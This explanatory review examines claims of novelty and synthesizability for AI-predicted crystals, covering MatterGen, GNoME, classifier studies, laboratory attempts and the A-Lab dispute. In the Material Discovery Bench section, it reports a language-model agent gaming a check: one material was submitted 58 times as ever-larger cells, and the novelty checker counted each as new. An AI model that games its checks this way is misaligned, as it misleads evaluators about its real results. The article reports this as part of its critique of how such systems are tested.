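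The same file includes a duplicate that the new matcher could not detect. The laboratory attempted four compounds, and only TaCr₂O₆ counted as a success. One of the others was Cr₂MoO₆, which chemists had made at high pressure and reported in 1978. The matcher classified it as novel because the ICSD didn't include that report.

Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, argues that the successful compound wasn't new either. Chemists had reported Ta₁/₂Cr₁/₂O₂ in 1971 and determined its structure in 1972. It has the same rutile structure as Microsoft's product, with tantalum and chromium sharing a site, and the dimensions of the repeating box differ by less than 1%. The two published structures look different only because one is turned by 90 degrees.

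#### What was in the training data

Juelsholt states in the abstract that the known compound was in MatterGen's training data, but the body of the paper supports a narrower claim. The training data contained close relatives of the compound, which were ordered versions of the same composition listed as TaCrO₄. Juelsholt shows three of them. The disordered structure from 1972 was in the reference set for the novelty check, but Juelsholt does not show that MatterGen had trained on it.

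The known compound was already in the reference set, so a gap in the set does not explain the failure to recognize it. Juelsholt attributes the failure to the difficulty of handling disorder and to the fact that one crystal can be described with differently oriented axes. The prediction also has two chromium atoms per tantalum atom, while the known compound has one, so a matcher that requires equal compositions would miss the connection for that reason alone.

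#### What the laboratory made

The team determined the product's composition by Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of the crystal until its calculated X-ray pattern fits the measured one. The model includes the share of each element on a site and displacement parameters, which describe how far the atoms move around their average positions. An error in one can distort the other. The team's published model had displacement parameters of zero, which is physically impossible because it would mean that the atoms did not move at all.

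Juelsholt refitted the team's data with realistic displacements and obtained Ta₀.₄₃Cr₀.₅₇O₂, which raised the estimated chromium oxide impurity from 2% to 10% by weight. A mass balance can't show which result is right, because both are roughly consistent with the recipe. If the starting powders contained two chromium atoms per tantalum atom, tantalum would make up about 40% of the metal in the main oxide at 10% impurity and about 34% at 2%. The reasons to prefer Juelsholt's version are its better fit and the impossible displacements in the original.

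Juelsholt also acknowledges that the new composition could be wrong, because the refit needed a correction for an instrument that the team had not described. At 43% tantalum, the product is closer to the known compound (50%) than to the predicted one (33%), but a more constrained fit gave 41%, which is slightly closer to the prediction.

#### Whether the composition matters

Nobody had reported the exact composition Ta₁/₃Cr₂/₃O₂, but tantalum and chromium are known to mix in this structure over a wide range of proportions, forming what chemists call a solid solution. A program could easily find a composition that no database contains by choosing an untried proportion, and it could propose an unlimited number of them.

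A new proportion could still be valuable if it improved a property. Microsoft reported a measured bulk modulus of 169 GPa, compared with 181 GPa for the known compound. The team had given its referees an uncertainty of ±11 GPa for an earlier estimate of 158 GPa. The 12 GPa gap is about as large as that uncertainty, so it gives no sign of an improvement but doesn't prove that the new composition is worse.

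The case is narrower than the title of Juelsholt's paper suggests. Among MatterGen's other public predictions, the only previously reported compounds Juelsholt could identify were some iron-based oxides. The MatterGen team had already said these were probably ordered versions of disordered compounds.

### How much of GNoME's list might be disordered

Jakob and colleagues estimated how common the problem is by training a neural network to predict from a chemical formula whether elements will share sites. They used 118,684 ICSD structures measured at room temperature and normal pressure, of which 35% were disordered. They left out compounds with partly empty sites. They held back 30% of the structures for testing, and the network classified 90% of these correctly. Guessing "ordered" every time would have scored 65%, and a simple rule based on which pairs of elements tend to mix scored 75%.

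The 90% figure may be too high for unfamiliar chemistry. The team split the data at random, and the 118,684 structures have only 79,788 distinct compositions, so some compositions in the test set probably also appeared in the training set.

The classifier predicted that 80 to 84% of the compounds on GNoME's released list would be disordered, compared with 39 to 47% of Materials Project entries with no ICSD counterpart. The lower figure in each range comes from a stricter threshold, at which the classifier had wrongly flagged just under 5% of the ordered compounds in the test as disordered.

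If that error rate held for GNoME, about four in five of its compounds really would be disordered. But GNoME's compositions tend to contain more elements than those in the training data, and Jakob and colleagues attach "a significant degree of uncertainty" to the result. If the classifier caught 95% of GNoME's disordered compounds but also flagged half of the ordered ones, a flagged share of 80% would correspond to a true share of about 67%. The University of Bayreuth's press release, *New Study Reveals Limitations of AI-Based Material Prediction* (2025), leaves out this uncertainty and warns that most compounds in one database could have markedly different properties from those predicted. The paper is milder and notes that an ordered model can still help estimate a disordered material's properties.

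Jakob and colleagues also tested the classifier on two small sets of predicted compounds that other chemists had judged to be disordered. It flagged 16 of 23 in one set and 9 of 10 in the other. Because neither set included ordered compounds, these tests cannot measure how often the classifier wrongly flags an ordered compound as disordered.

The experiments by Di Gianluca and colleagues are more informative, since they include both kinds of prediction:

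| Predicted chance of disorder | Compounds attempted | Formed an ordered structure known from the databases | Formed a disordered version of the prediction | Other outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | 14 | 0 | 9 | 5 |
| 50% or below | 20 | 8 | 1 | 11 |

The classifier separated the two groups well, though the sample is small and the attempts all used one method of synthesis. Disorder is also uncertain in three of the nine products classed as disordered, because the predicted ordered structure fits their X-ray data equally well. Two of the three contain iron and cobalt, which are neighbours in the periodic table and scatter X-rays almost identically, so the extra lines that would reveal their ordering have at most 0.04% of the intensity of the strongest line.

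#### Searching for known disordered parents

In *Navigating Order-(Dis)order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions*, Yamazaki, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead looked for disordered compounds already on record. They call an ordered crystal the "child" of a disordered "parent" if mixing some of the child's elements produces the parent's structure.

Their program treats two or more of a crystal's elements as the same element, recalculates the symmetry, and searches the ICSD for a disordered compound with the resulting description. It tries every combination, 4 for a crystal with three elements and 26 for one with five. In TaCr₂O₆, treating tantalum and chromium as one element gives an ordinary rutile crystal with a single kind of metal site, which also describes the 1972 compound. The description omits the proportions of the mixed elements, so in principle the program can find this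 parent even though its composition differs.

| Set of ordered crystals | Number checked | Share with a known disordered parent |
|---|---|---|
| GNoME, stable crystals | 50,000 | 0.73% |
| Alex-MP-20, used to train MatterGen | 50,000 | 3.75% |
| ICSD, ordered entries | 58,116 | 6.13% |
| MP-20 | 36,183 | 23.27% |

The 0.73% for GNoME is about a hundredth of Jakob and colleagues' estimate, but the two figures measure different things. The classifier predicts whether each compound would be disordered if somebody made it. The family-tree search counts only compounds whose disordered parent somebody has already made and recorded, so it gives a lower bound. If nobody has explored a combination of elements, the search finds no parent, even if those elements would readily mix.

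That limitation applies to most of GNoME. Nguyen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery*, examined 5,000 crystals that Google DeepMind had released as structure files. Only 3.6% used a combination of elements that also occurs in the ICSD's entries since 1980. The released files are not a random sample, so the share in the full list may be somewhat higher, but the great majority of GNoME's crystals probably have no possible parent on record. Parents are much more common among combinations of elements that chemists have already explored. The search found them for 21 of the 35 compounds that the A-Lab, an automated laboratory, had reported making from the Materials Project's and GNoME's predictions.

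A low score on this test could therefore mean either that a list avoids disordered chemistry or that it covers chemistry in which nobody has yet had the chance to observe disorder.

### Duplicates and substitutions

An ordinary matcher also counts a crystal as new when it is a known structure with one element replaced by a similar one. Negishi and Walsh measured how often this happens in five generators trained on MP-20. They drew 10,000 crystals from each, removed those with implausible chemistry, and kept those no more than 100 meV per atom above the hull according to a learned potential. For each remaining crystal that did not duplicate a training crystal, they picked up to six similar training crystals, substituted in the generated crystal's elements, relaxed the results, and checked whether any matched the generated crystal.

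| Source of the crystals | Duplicate of a training crystal | Reachable by substitution | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatterGen | 20.5% | 60.6% | 18.9% |
| Crystalite | 29.6% | 60.5% | 9.9% |
| Chemeleon2 | 8.3% | 80.3% | 11.4% |
| Test part of MP-20 | 5.4% | 88.4% | 6.2% |

For each of the five generators, 81 to 92% of the crystals were duplicates or substitutions. Crystalite had the highest mSUN score on the LeMat-GenBench leaderboard in June 2026, but only about a tenth of its crystals were neither duplicates nor substitutions. Chemeleon2's reinforcement learning rewards novelty, and it produced the fewest duplicates. But its share of crystals that were neither was unremarkable, which suggests that the training mainly replaced duplicates with substitutions.

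The last row of the table shows that 88.4% of the crystals in the MP-20 test set are substitutions too. These crystals come from the Materials Project, and many are known from experiments. Chemists have long found real compounds by substitution, so a high rate of it is a problem only for the claim that a generator can go beyond what a much simpler program could do.

Simple programs are strong competitors on stability. In a 2025 comparison by Szymanski and Bartel, which Song and colleagues cite, ion exchange did better than four generative techniques at producing stable crystals. Ion exchange replaces the ions in known compounds with similar ones. Song and colleagues then measured how many crystals in each set had a composition that none of the 55 databases contained:

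| Set | Share with an unrecorded composition |
|---|---|
| GNoME | 91.0% |
| CDVAE, a generator from 2021 | 60.0% |
| MatterGen | 34.0% |
| Ion exchange | 25.8% |
| Random enumeration | 16.7% |
| CrystaLLM | 0.2% |

MatterGen's lead over ion exchange is modest. The comparison is also slightly biased against ion exchange, because researchers used substitution to fill much of the computed databases.

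Song and colleagues' main result, that 55 to 100% of the crystals in each set are not new, depends on their broadest criterion. Under that criterion, a crystal is not new if it has the same ratio of elements and the same symmetry group as a recorded one, even if the elements differ. The paper acknowledges that two crystals can match on both and still have different structures, so GNoME's figure of 55% is an upper limit on how many of its crystals repeat known structure types.

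#### Crystals with almost no symmetry

MatterGen's crystals that are neither duplicates nor substitutions, which might seem to be its most original output, are concentrated among those with low symmetry. None of its cubic crystals and only 1% of its tetragonal and hexagonal ones were of this kind. Negishi and Walsh conclude that current generators have more potential for exploring low-symmetry structures.

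Putting different elements on equivalent sites lowers a crystal's symmetry, so an ordered version of a disordered compound often has very little. The lowest possible symmetry, called P1, accounts for less than 1% of ICSD entries but nearly half of the output of some generators. In the family-tree search, Yamazaki and colleagues found that for generators that place every atom freely, between nearly half and almost all of the crystals with a known disordered parent were P1. When the team checked such crystals from two generators with DFT, roughly 80 to 90% were within 100 meV per atom of the hull, so a stability filter would have let most of them through.

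The two studies tested different samples, so nobody knows how many of MatterGen's apparently new crystals have disordered parents. Running the family-tree search on those crystals would be a simple way to find out.

Yamazaki and colleagues recommend generators that build in symmetry from the start, and report that these produce children of known disordered parents two to four times less often. The advantage is less consistent than that range suggests. Among generators trained on MP-20, the share of such children was 3.4% for WyFormer, which builds in symmetry, and 6.9% for MatterGen, which doesn't. But the share for DiffCSP++, which also builds in symmetry, was 4.5%, slightly higher than the 4.2% for FlowMM, which places atoms freely.

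The training data may be part of the cause. Nearly a quarter of MP-20's crystals have known disordered parents, so a model that imitates the dataset faithfully will learn to produce more crystals of this kind. MP-20's origins are also unclear. It is supposed to contain ICSD compounds with at most 20 atoms in the repeating box, but it has about 45,000 entries, and Yamazaki and colleagues could find only around 20,000 unique ordered ICSD structures of that size.

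### Predicted crystals and the experimental record

Nguyen and colleagues asked how close predicted crystals are to the ones chemists have made. They described 167,500 ICSD entries numerically, grouped similar structures and went through the groups in order of publication. Of 16,582 newly reported formulas, 82.9% joined an existing group. The share of entries that started a new group fell from 40.2% in the 1930s to 2.6% in the 2010s.

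They then froze the map at 2010 and placed other crystals on it. A crystal counted as familiar if it lay within the distance that covers 95% of a group's members. Of the real crystals reported after 2010, 60.6% were familiar, compared with 36.4% of the GNoME sample and 35.8% of purely theoretical entries in the Materials Project. MatterGen's public sample, which has only 386 crystals, scored about 13 percentage points lower than the real crystals. Since GNoME and the theoretical entries scored almost the same, unfamiliarity does not seem to be specific to AI. It also doesn't show that a crystal is wrong, because about 40% of the real ones were unfamiliar too.

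GNoME's sample shows how this can be consistent with the finding that most generated crystals are substitutions. About 77% of its crystals have the same ratios of elements as compounds on record, but 96.4% combine elements that do not occur together in the ICSD's entries since 1980.

None of the 5,000 GNoME crystals had the same formula as an ICSD entry from this period. This reflects the sample more than GNoME, because Google DeepMind's own search had found 4,235 shared compositions, about 1% of its list. A random sample of 5,000 should have contained about 50. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the rule for choosing the released files is not fully documented.

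### Degrees of novelty

"New" can thus mean several things, and they require different evidence. The table below starts with the weakest claim.

| Claim | What somebody has to show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New entry | No match in a named reference set, at stated tolerances | Cr₂MoO₆, which chemists had made but the ICSD lacked |
| New composition in a known solid solution | An untried proportion of elements already known to mix in that structure | Microsoft's tantalum-chromium oxide |
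| New ordering | Separate sites for elements that share a site in the known compound | YAl₃Cu₂, made by Di Gianluca and colleagues |
| New compound in a known structure type | No earlier report of the compound, ordered or disordered, and a measured structure | GdPt₂Ge, also made by Di Gianluca and colleagues |
| New structure family | No close relative through substitution, disorder or overall structure | A group of cuprate superconductors with no recorded members before 1986 |

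A program can establish the first claim without help, and the novelty part of an mSUN score tests only that claim. The repacked single elements that reinforcement learning produced were new entries in this sense.

Juelsholt proposes that a new composition in a solid solution matters in two situations. Either nobody had expected those elements to mix in that structure, or the exact proportion makes the material better at something. A referee can check both claims, and the second requires measuring the known compositions as well as the new one.

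A claim of a new ordering needs direct evidence that the elements are on separate sites. Di Gianluca and colleagues tested both an ordered and a randomly mixed model against their YAl₃Cu₂ data, and the mixed model fitted clearly worse. Their iron-cobalt compounds would need a different measurement, such as neutron diffraction, which distinguishes those two elements far better than X-rays do.

Most worthwhile discoveries will be new compounds in known structure types, as they were before AI. Claims of new structure families deserve the most scrutiny because real examples are rare. A long list of apparent new families could consist of known disordered compounds described as ordered crystals with lower symmetry, and a matcher that compares only ordered crystals cannot identify these duplicates.

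## From predicted stability to a compound that can be made

Chemists may be unable to make a compound even if its predicted energy is correct and it has passed a thorough novelty check. A synthesis starts from particular ingredients and stops after hours or days, often before the atoms have settled into their lowest-energy arrangement. Chemists have therefore made many compounds that lie above the hull and failed to make many that lie on it.

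### How far above the hull known compounds lie

A crystal is metastable if another arrangement of its atoms has a lower energy but the atoms have no easy way to reach it. *The thermodynamic scale of inorganic crystalline metastability* (Sun, Dacek and colleagues, 2016) reports that 50.5% of 29,902 known inorganic crystalline phases with DFT energies in the Materials Project are metastable. Half of the metastable phases lay within 15 meV per atom of the hull, and 90% within 67 meV. For nitrides, whose strong bonds can hold atoms in unfavourable positions, the figures were 63 and 195 meV.

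The upper end of this range is uncertain. Sun and colleagues left out disordered compounds. They also left out the highest-energy fifth of the metastable entries, because a manual survey suggested that about a fifth of the database was hypothetical or unphysical. The 67 meV figure is therefore the 90th percentile of the remaining entries, or roughly the 72nd percentile of all the metastable entries. The metastable share also depends on whether one counts crystal structures or compositions, since a composition with several known structures can still have a stable one among them. *Physical descriptor for the Gibbs energy of inorganic crystalline solids* puts the share at about 34% of compositions.

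A strict cut-off at the hull would reject about half of the crystals in Sun and colleagues' data, while a looser cut-off admits many that nobody has made. Prein, O'Leary and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* that the Materials Project listed 21 structures of silica (SiO₂) within 10 meV per atom of the hull, but cristobalite, a common form of silica, was not among them.

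Sun and colleagues' figures cover only crystals that have been made, so a chemist can't use them to estimate how likely it is that a crystal 60 meV above the hull can be made. *Machine‐Learning‐Assisted Discovery and Accelerated Synthesis of Metal Phosphosulfides* also counts the candidates that haven't been made, among compounds of metals with phosphorus and sulfur. Researchers have made 60% of the candidates on the hull, 3% of those between 50 and 100 meV per atom above it, and 2% of those higher. These percentages are lower bounds on the share that can be made, because some of the other candidates may be possible but untried.

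Sun and colleagues propose that most metastable crystals were once the most stable form under other conditions, and that their atoms were trapped in place when those conditions changed. Diamond, for example, forms under high pressure and survives at the surface. On this view, a laboratory may be unable to make a crystal only 20 meV above the hull if the crystal is not the most stable form at any temperature or pressure the laboratory can produce.

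### Why a stable compound may not form

To make an oxide, a chemist usually mixes powders and heats them until they react where the grains touch. The powders can often react in more than one way. In *Thermodynamic assessment of machine learning models for solid-state synthesis prediction*, Schlesinger, Hjaltason and colleagues (2026) compare two oxides at almost the same height above the hull, LaGaO₃ at 33 meV per atom and LaNb₃O₉ at 31. The ingredients of LaNb₃O₉ can also form LaNbO₄, in a reaction that releases 115 meV per atom more energy than forming the intended product. For LaGaO₃, the best competing reaction has an advantage of only 57 meV per atom.

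They combine such figures into a score for each recipe:

selectivity score = w₀ × reaction energy + w₁ × primary competition + w₂ × secondary competition

Primary competition is the advantage just described. Secondary competition measures how strongly the finished product tends to react with leftover ingredients. The weights w set how much each term counts. A lower score is better, and LaGaO₃ scores 40 meV per atom while LaNb₃O₉ scores 102.

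Of 2,495 published reactions that yielded three-element oxides, 92% scored below 100. Schlesinger and colleagues therefore treat a new material as an unlikely candidate if its energy above hull exceeds 100 meV per atom or its best recipe scores above 100. They don't regard either limit as strict, and the published recipe for LaNb₃O₉ falls just outside the second. When they applied both limits to 2,673 oxides proposed by an AI generator, 1,057 passed the first and 427 passed both.

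The selectivity score does not account for how fast atoms move, and it covers only recipes with two solid ingredients and no solid by-product. In *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery*, Bassen, Bunstine and colleagues (2026) show what else can go wrong. They tested recipes written by chemists and by a language model for a family of layered oxides. All the first recipes for La₄Ni₃O₁₀, a known compound, failed because the temperature and oxygen pressure were too low, but a second round succeeded. Recipes for Sm₂CoO₄, also a known compound, failed in both rounds. The only published synthesis grew it from a melt heated by lasers, and Bassen and colleagues think atoms moved too slowly through their solid powders.

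Ingredients can also evaporate, which leaves the mixture short of an element. Prein and colleagues acknowledge that they weighed out their powders without allowing for this and probably lost some purity.

Whether a compound can be made depends partly on the recipe, and firing conditions alone can decide the outcome. In *What Do LLMs Use to Judge Synthesis Recipes?*, van Tilborg, Pasca and colleagues (2026) tried to make eight oxides under the same 30 sets of conditions, with fixed ingredients for each oxide. One previously unreported oxide made up anywhere from 0% to 96% of the sample, depending on the conditions.

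### Classifiers trained without failures

A synthesizability classifier is trained on records of past syntheses to predict whether a compound can be made. Its positive examples are compounds that chemists have made. Laboratories rarely publish failed attempts, so it has almost no true negative examples. The rest of its training data consists of unlabeled hypothetical compounds, including some that are impossible to make and some that nobody has tried to make.

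Positive-unlabelled learning is the usual response. In a common version, a program treats a random part of the unlabelled set as negative and trains a classifier to separate it from the known compounds. It repeats this with other random parts and averages each compound's scores. Compounds that consistently resemble the known ones score high, and the program usually counts anything above 0.5 as synthesizable.

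The missing failures distort the measured accuracy. Recall, the share of known compounds that the classifier accepts, is easy to measure, but a classifier that accepted everything would have perfect recall. Measuring precision, the share of accepted compounds that can be made, requires knowing which accepted compounds cannot be made. Prein and colleagues' classifier had a recall of 82% and a precision of 76% on a test that counted every unmade compound as a negative. If half of the unmade compounds it accepted could in fact be made, its true precision on that test would be 88%.

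The test can also overstate a classifier's performance. About 28% of Prein and colleagues' compositions were known compounds, and the two percentages imply that the classifier accepted roughly 10% of the rest. If all of those were mistakes, and only 1% of the candidates in a new pool could be made, the classifier's precision there would be about 8%.

The choice of unlabelled examples matters too. According to van Tilborg and colleagues, one classifier reached 98.6% accuracy against 80,000 computer-selected negatives. This accuracy measures how well the classifier separates known compounds from those negatives, which may be much easier than predicting the result of an experiment.

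Schlesinger and colleagues tested four published classifiers on their 2,673 generated oxides:

| Method | Share of all oxides accepted | Share accepted among the 679 more than 200 meV/atom above the hull |
|---|---|---|
| PU-CGNF | 77% | 56% |
| SynCoTrain | 72% | 66% |
| PU-CGCNN | 50% | 39% |
| SynthNN | 14% | falls to zero for the least stable |
| Both thermodynamic limits | 16% | 0% |

The thermodynamic limits can be wrong because they rest on energies from the learned potential CHGNet, and a useful classifier should sometimes disagree with them. But it is hard to defend accepting more than half of the crystals that lie over 200 meV above the hull. All four classifiers gave the same answer for only about 14% of the oxides.

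SynthNN looks best here because its overall rate is close to that of the thermodynamic limits, but it rejected three quarters of the 136 oxides that CHGNet placed on the hull. Which classifier is too lenient also depends on the test. In Prein and colleagues' test, which used different data and a different threshold, SynthNN had a precision of 43%, worse than a simple cut-off at 50 meV above the hull.

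### A classifier applied to GNoME

In *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran 554,054 GNoME structures through two such classifiers. The first uses only a crystal's formula, its symmetry and the type of position each element occupies. The second uses the full structure, and is a version of PU-CGCNN that the team trained further on 4,052 recently made crystals. The second classifier accepted 347,833 structures (63%), but only 92,310 (about 17%) passed both.

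In tests, the first classifier accepted 88% of known structures, 22% of hypothetical ones, and 84% of 2,019 newly made structures not seen in training. The team reports 91% accuracy for the second. These figures have the weakness described above because none of the tests includes a compound that somebody tried and failed to make.

The most relevant check used 17 GNoME structures that match crystals chemists have made. Both classifiers accepted 11 of them, or 65%, about four times the acceptance rate for the whole list. This suggests that the combined filter helps identify crystals that can be made, though with only 17 cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 38% to 86%. The result would also overstate the filter's performance if any of the 17 were among the crystals used for the extra training. As with the 736 matches that Google DeepMind counted, there is no record of failed attempts.

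Xin and colleagues warn that much of the accepted list may be disordered. The list includes 55,619 four-element compounds, and 81% of these contain three or more metals, compared with 23% of the four-element compounds that chemists have made. In 39,067 (70%) of the accepted four-element compounds, at least two of the metals have atomic radii within 15% of each other, so they could easily share sites. The classifiers cannot assess disorder.

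### What happened when chemists tried

The best evidence comes from teams that chose a list of predicted compounds, tried to make all of them and reported the failures. Di Gianluca and colleagues did this with 34 compounds and also reviewed earlier attempts. Gautier and colleagues searched one well-understood family of three-element compounds, and Narayan and colleagues looked for sulfides and selenides in systems with no known three-element compound. Prein and colleagues used their classifier to choose oxides from 4.4 million computed structures, including those from GNoME.

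| Team | Compounds attempted | Formed in a predicted structure | Not previously reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gautier and colleagues | 16 | 15 | 15 |
| Narayan and colleagues | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Prein and colleagues | 24, of which 16 measured | 7 | 1 |
| Di Gianluca and colleagues | 34 | 6 | 3, or 4 with YAl₃Cu₂ |

In a further project on oxides, Montoya and colleagues found new compounds in only one of six predicted systems, and these were not the compounds they had predicted.

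Gautier and colleagues' success shows that energy calculations can guide synthesis very well under favourable conditions. Their six purest products lay at least 130 meV per atom below the competing phases, about five times the median margin of the compounds that Di Gianluca and colleagues made. A margin that large is more meaningful because Gautier and colleagues had filled in the competing phases themselves, including hypothetical ones modelled on related compounds.

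Prein and colleagues report a success rate of 44% (7 of 16). They count another eight samples, which stuck to their crucibles, as unfinished. Di Gianluca and colleagues note that six of the seven successes were already known compounds. The seventh, Y₂MnFeO₆, made up 3.3% of its sample.

Six of the 16 measured targets came from GNoME. One, Nd₃BTeO₉, formed nearly pure, though an earlier paper had reported making it. Another sample had the right composition but may have had a known structure, and the other four failed.

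Some of Di Gianluca and colleagues' failures began in the databases. Of the 31 targets that appeared in more than one database, 14 were below the hull in one and above it in another. For Ti₂Pt₈Ge and Ti₂Pt₈Si, the margins in two databases differed by roughly 100 meV per atom, although both listed the same competing phases.

They then looked for a pattern in the results. Eleven targets had a predicted chance of disorder under 20%, lay below the hull in one database, and were predicted by a learned potential to be dynamically stable, meaning that small displacements of the atoms would not make the structure collapse. Eight of the 11 formed either a predicted structure or another ordered one with the same composition, and none of the other 23 did. The criteria separate the results well, but they were derived from those same 34 results, so they need testing on new compounds.

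A failed attempt doesn't prove that a compound can't be made. In Bassen and colleagues' first round, recipes for known compounds produced at least some of the target 83% of the time when chemists wrote them and 75% when the language model did. If all 34 of Di Gianluca and colleagues' targets could be made and each attempt had an 80% chance of working, about 27 should have formed, but only eight did. The methods and chemistry differ, but recipe failures are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

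For previously unreported compounds, Bassen and colleagues' first-round success rates were 17% for chemists and 22% for the language model. For these compounds, they counted any sign of a new phase as a success, whether or not it was the target. Their main discovery, Ba₃PtO₅, formed by accident when an ingredient reacted with the platinum crucible.

### Material Discovery Bench

Language-model agents can now run the whole computational search and write a synthesis recipe. Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench* tests this on dielectrics, electrical insulators used in chips. The aim is to find one that conducts heat well, so that manufacturers can stack memory and logic without overheating them. A candidate must have a thermal conductivity above 20 watts per metre-kelvin, a dielectric constant below 10 and a minimum stiffness, and it must be dynamically stable. The published criteria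 don't include a limit on energy above hull, so a passing crystal might still decompose into other compounds.

The company checks candidates with DFT. It also asks each agent how to make its material as a thin film, and a language model grades the answer against criteria written by experts in thin-film deposition. The page as it stood in August 2026 gives these results for the four models with published recipe grades:

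| Model | Finds per run that passed the computed tests | New materials with a graded recipe | Plausible recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.0 | 80 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.4 | 222 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.0 | 43 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.7 | 160 | 0 |

Three other models averaged between 1.3 and 3.0 finds per run and also produced no plausible recipe. The leaderboard reports GPT-5.6 Sol's finds as an average per run (4.0) but its plausible recipes as a total (1, from 80 materials). The graders considered another 14 of its recipes possible to attempt but unlikely to work, and 65 critically flawed.

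These grades measure the recipes more than the materials. A material may have a good recipe even if the one proposed is bad, and a compound that is hard to deposit as a film may be easy to make as a powder. Other evidence suggests that language models are weak at this task. When van Tilborg and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol which of two recipes would give a purer product, it was right 72% of the time. Its accuracy fell only to 68% when they hid the identity of every chemical, because it was mostly judging by temperature.

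Discovered Materials designed, ran and graded the benchmark, and no outside group has confirmed the results. The company said it was trying to make the one material with a plausible recipe, but it had reported no laboratory result. It also found agents exploiting flaws in the checks. Claude Fable 5 submitted one material 58 times in one run by describing it with increasingly large repeating cells, which the novelty checker accepted as different crystals.

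### What a synthesizability score adds

A synthesizability score compares a crystal with those chemists have already made, so it can reflect patterns that the energy doesn't capture, such as which combinations of elements react well in a furnace. On Prein and colleagues' test, a cut-off at 50 meV above the hull had about the same recall as their classifier, but its precision was 53%, compared with 76% for the classifier.

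The score is still an approximate verifier, and it partly reflects what chemists tend to make. It tends to favour crystals that resemble known ones, and most of Prein and colleagues' successes had the structure of a known compound. This makes it least reliable for the unfamiliar element combinations that make up most of GNoME's list. As a second check, it can catch errors that DFT misses because its errors have different causes. But both checks can miss disorder, since Prein and colleagues, like Xin and colleagues, trained their classifier on ordered structures.

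As with DFT, selecting the highest-scoring candidates also selects for the classifier's errors. When Prein and colleagues ranked candidates by composition alone, improbable orderings such as ScTa₅Nb₆Tc₁₂ ranked highly, and none of the nine compounds they tried formed. When they ranked by structure alone, compounds with unrealistic chemistry, such as AsH₄F₇, ranked highly. Combining the two rankings removed many of these cases, and all 24 later targets scored highly on both. The team did not try any low-scoring compounds for comparison, so the 44% success rate doesn't show how much the score helped.

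## The A-Lab dispute: when software also reads the experiment

A laboratory test may not be a fully independent check on a simulation. What forms in a furnace does not depend on anyone's calculations, but someone still has to work out what the resulting powder contains. If that work starts from the predicted structure, the experiment can miss some of the simulation's errors. This happened at the A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, and the dispute over its results lasted more than two years.

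### From target to verdict

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, Nature, 2023) described the A-Lab. The team chose its targets from Materials Project entries that lay within 10 meV per atom of the hull and had no match in the ICSD. They excluded radioactive, toxic and very rare elements, along with compositions that appeared in a handbook of inorganic substances or in a collection of recipes that software had extracted from over 24,000 publications. Of the 432 remaining candidates, 146 were predicted to be stable in air, and from these the team picked 58 whose ingredients were easy to get.

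For each target, software proposed up to five recipes based on 33,343 published procedures. It started with the most common ingredients for the target's elements, then adapted recipes for similar compounds. For MgNi(PO₃)₄, a phosphate of magnesium and nickel, it took a recipe for a barium magnesium phosphate and replaced the barium carbonate with nickel oxide. A second model predicted the temperature, 900 °C in this case.

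Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground the product and put it in an X-ray diffractometer for an eight-minute scan. A neural network then identified the phases in the sample, and a second program checked the identification and estimated the amount of each phase.

If the target made up less than half of the sample, another algorithm used the identified by-products to plan a better route. For example, the first recipes for CaFe₂P₂O₉ formed two phosphates that would release only 8 meV per atom when they reacted to form the target. The algorithm found a route through a different intermediate, which would release 77 meV per atom, and the yield reached 75%. Because the software's reading of each sample guided the next attempt, a misreading could also misdirect the search.

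In 17 days the A-Lab tried 355 recipes and, by its own analysis, made 41 of the 58 targets. The literature-based recipes produced 35 of these, and the other six needed the route-planning algorithm. The abstract called all 41 "novel compounds".

### What a powder pattern can show

When X-rays of a single wavelength hit a crystal, the waves scattered by parallel layers of atoms reinforce each other only at certain angles:

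wavelength = 2 × layer spacing × sin θ

where 2θ is the angle between the incoming and outgoing beams. A powder contains tiny crystals pointing in every direction, so the measurement produces a graph of intensity against angle, with a series of peaks. The positions of the peaks depend on the size and shape of the crystal's repeating box, and their heights depend on which atoms are where. Reducing a three-dimensional structure to one graph loses information, and different structures can produce nearly identical graphs.

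Rietveld refinement, which the MatterGen team also used, needs a proposed structure for each phase that might be present, and it estimates how much of each there is. The usual measure of the mismatch between the calculated and measured patterns is

R_wp = √[ Σ w (observed − calculated)² / Σ w (observed)² ]

where the sums cover every measured angle and the weights w favour the more precise points. The procedure improves the structures it starts with, but it does not look for a phase that nobody has proposed. A low R_wp shows that a model fits, not that it fits better than the alternatives.

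Giving two elements separate sites often adds peaks to the pattern. The strength of these ordering peaks depends on how differently the two elements scatter X-rays, which roughly follows their numbers of electrons. In the simplest case, two elements alternate on otherwise identical sites and nothing else scatters. An ordering peak is then weaker than a main peak by a factor of about

(difference in electrons)² / (sum of electrons)²

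For nickel (28 electrons) and antimony (51), this is about 8%, which should be easy to see. For indium (49) and antimony, it is 0.04%, which a quick scan would almost certainly miss.

*Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a critique of the A-Lab's results, shows that the predicted ordering of nickel and antimony in one A-Lab product, Zn₃Ni₄(SbO₆)₂, would cause a very strong peak near 18°. The measured pattern lacks this peak, so the predicted ordering was absent. In another product, InSb₃Pb₄O₁₃, ordering the indium and antimony would hardly change the pattern, so the scan could not show whether the A-Lab had made the predicted crystal or the disordered version that chemists reported in 1985.

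### MgTi₂NiO₆ from prediction to dispute

The Materials Project predicted that MgTi₂NiO₆ would have a structure like that of the mineral ilmenite, with magnesium and nickel on separate sites. In 2005, chemists reported Ni₀.₅Mg₀.₅TiO₃, which has the same proportions of elements and the same basic structure, but with magnesium and nickel sharing a site at random. This compound was in the ICSD, but the Materials Project contains only ordered structures, so its ordered entry had no experimental counterpart and became a target.

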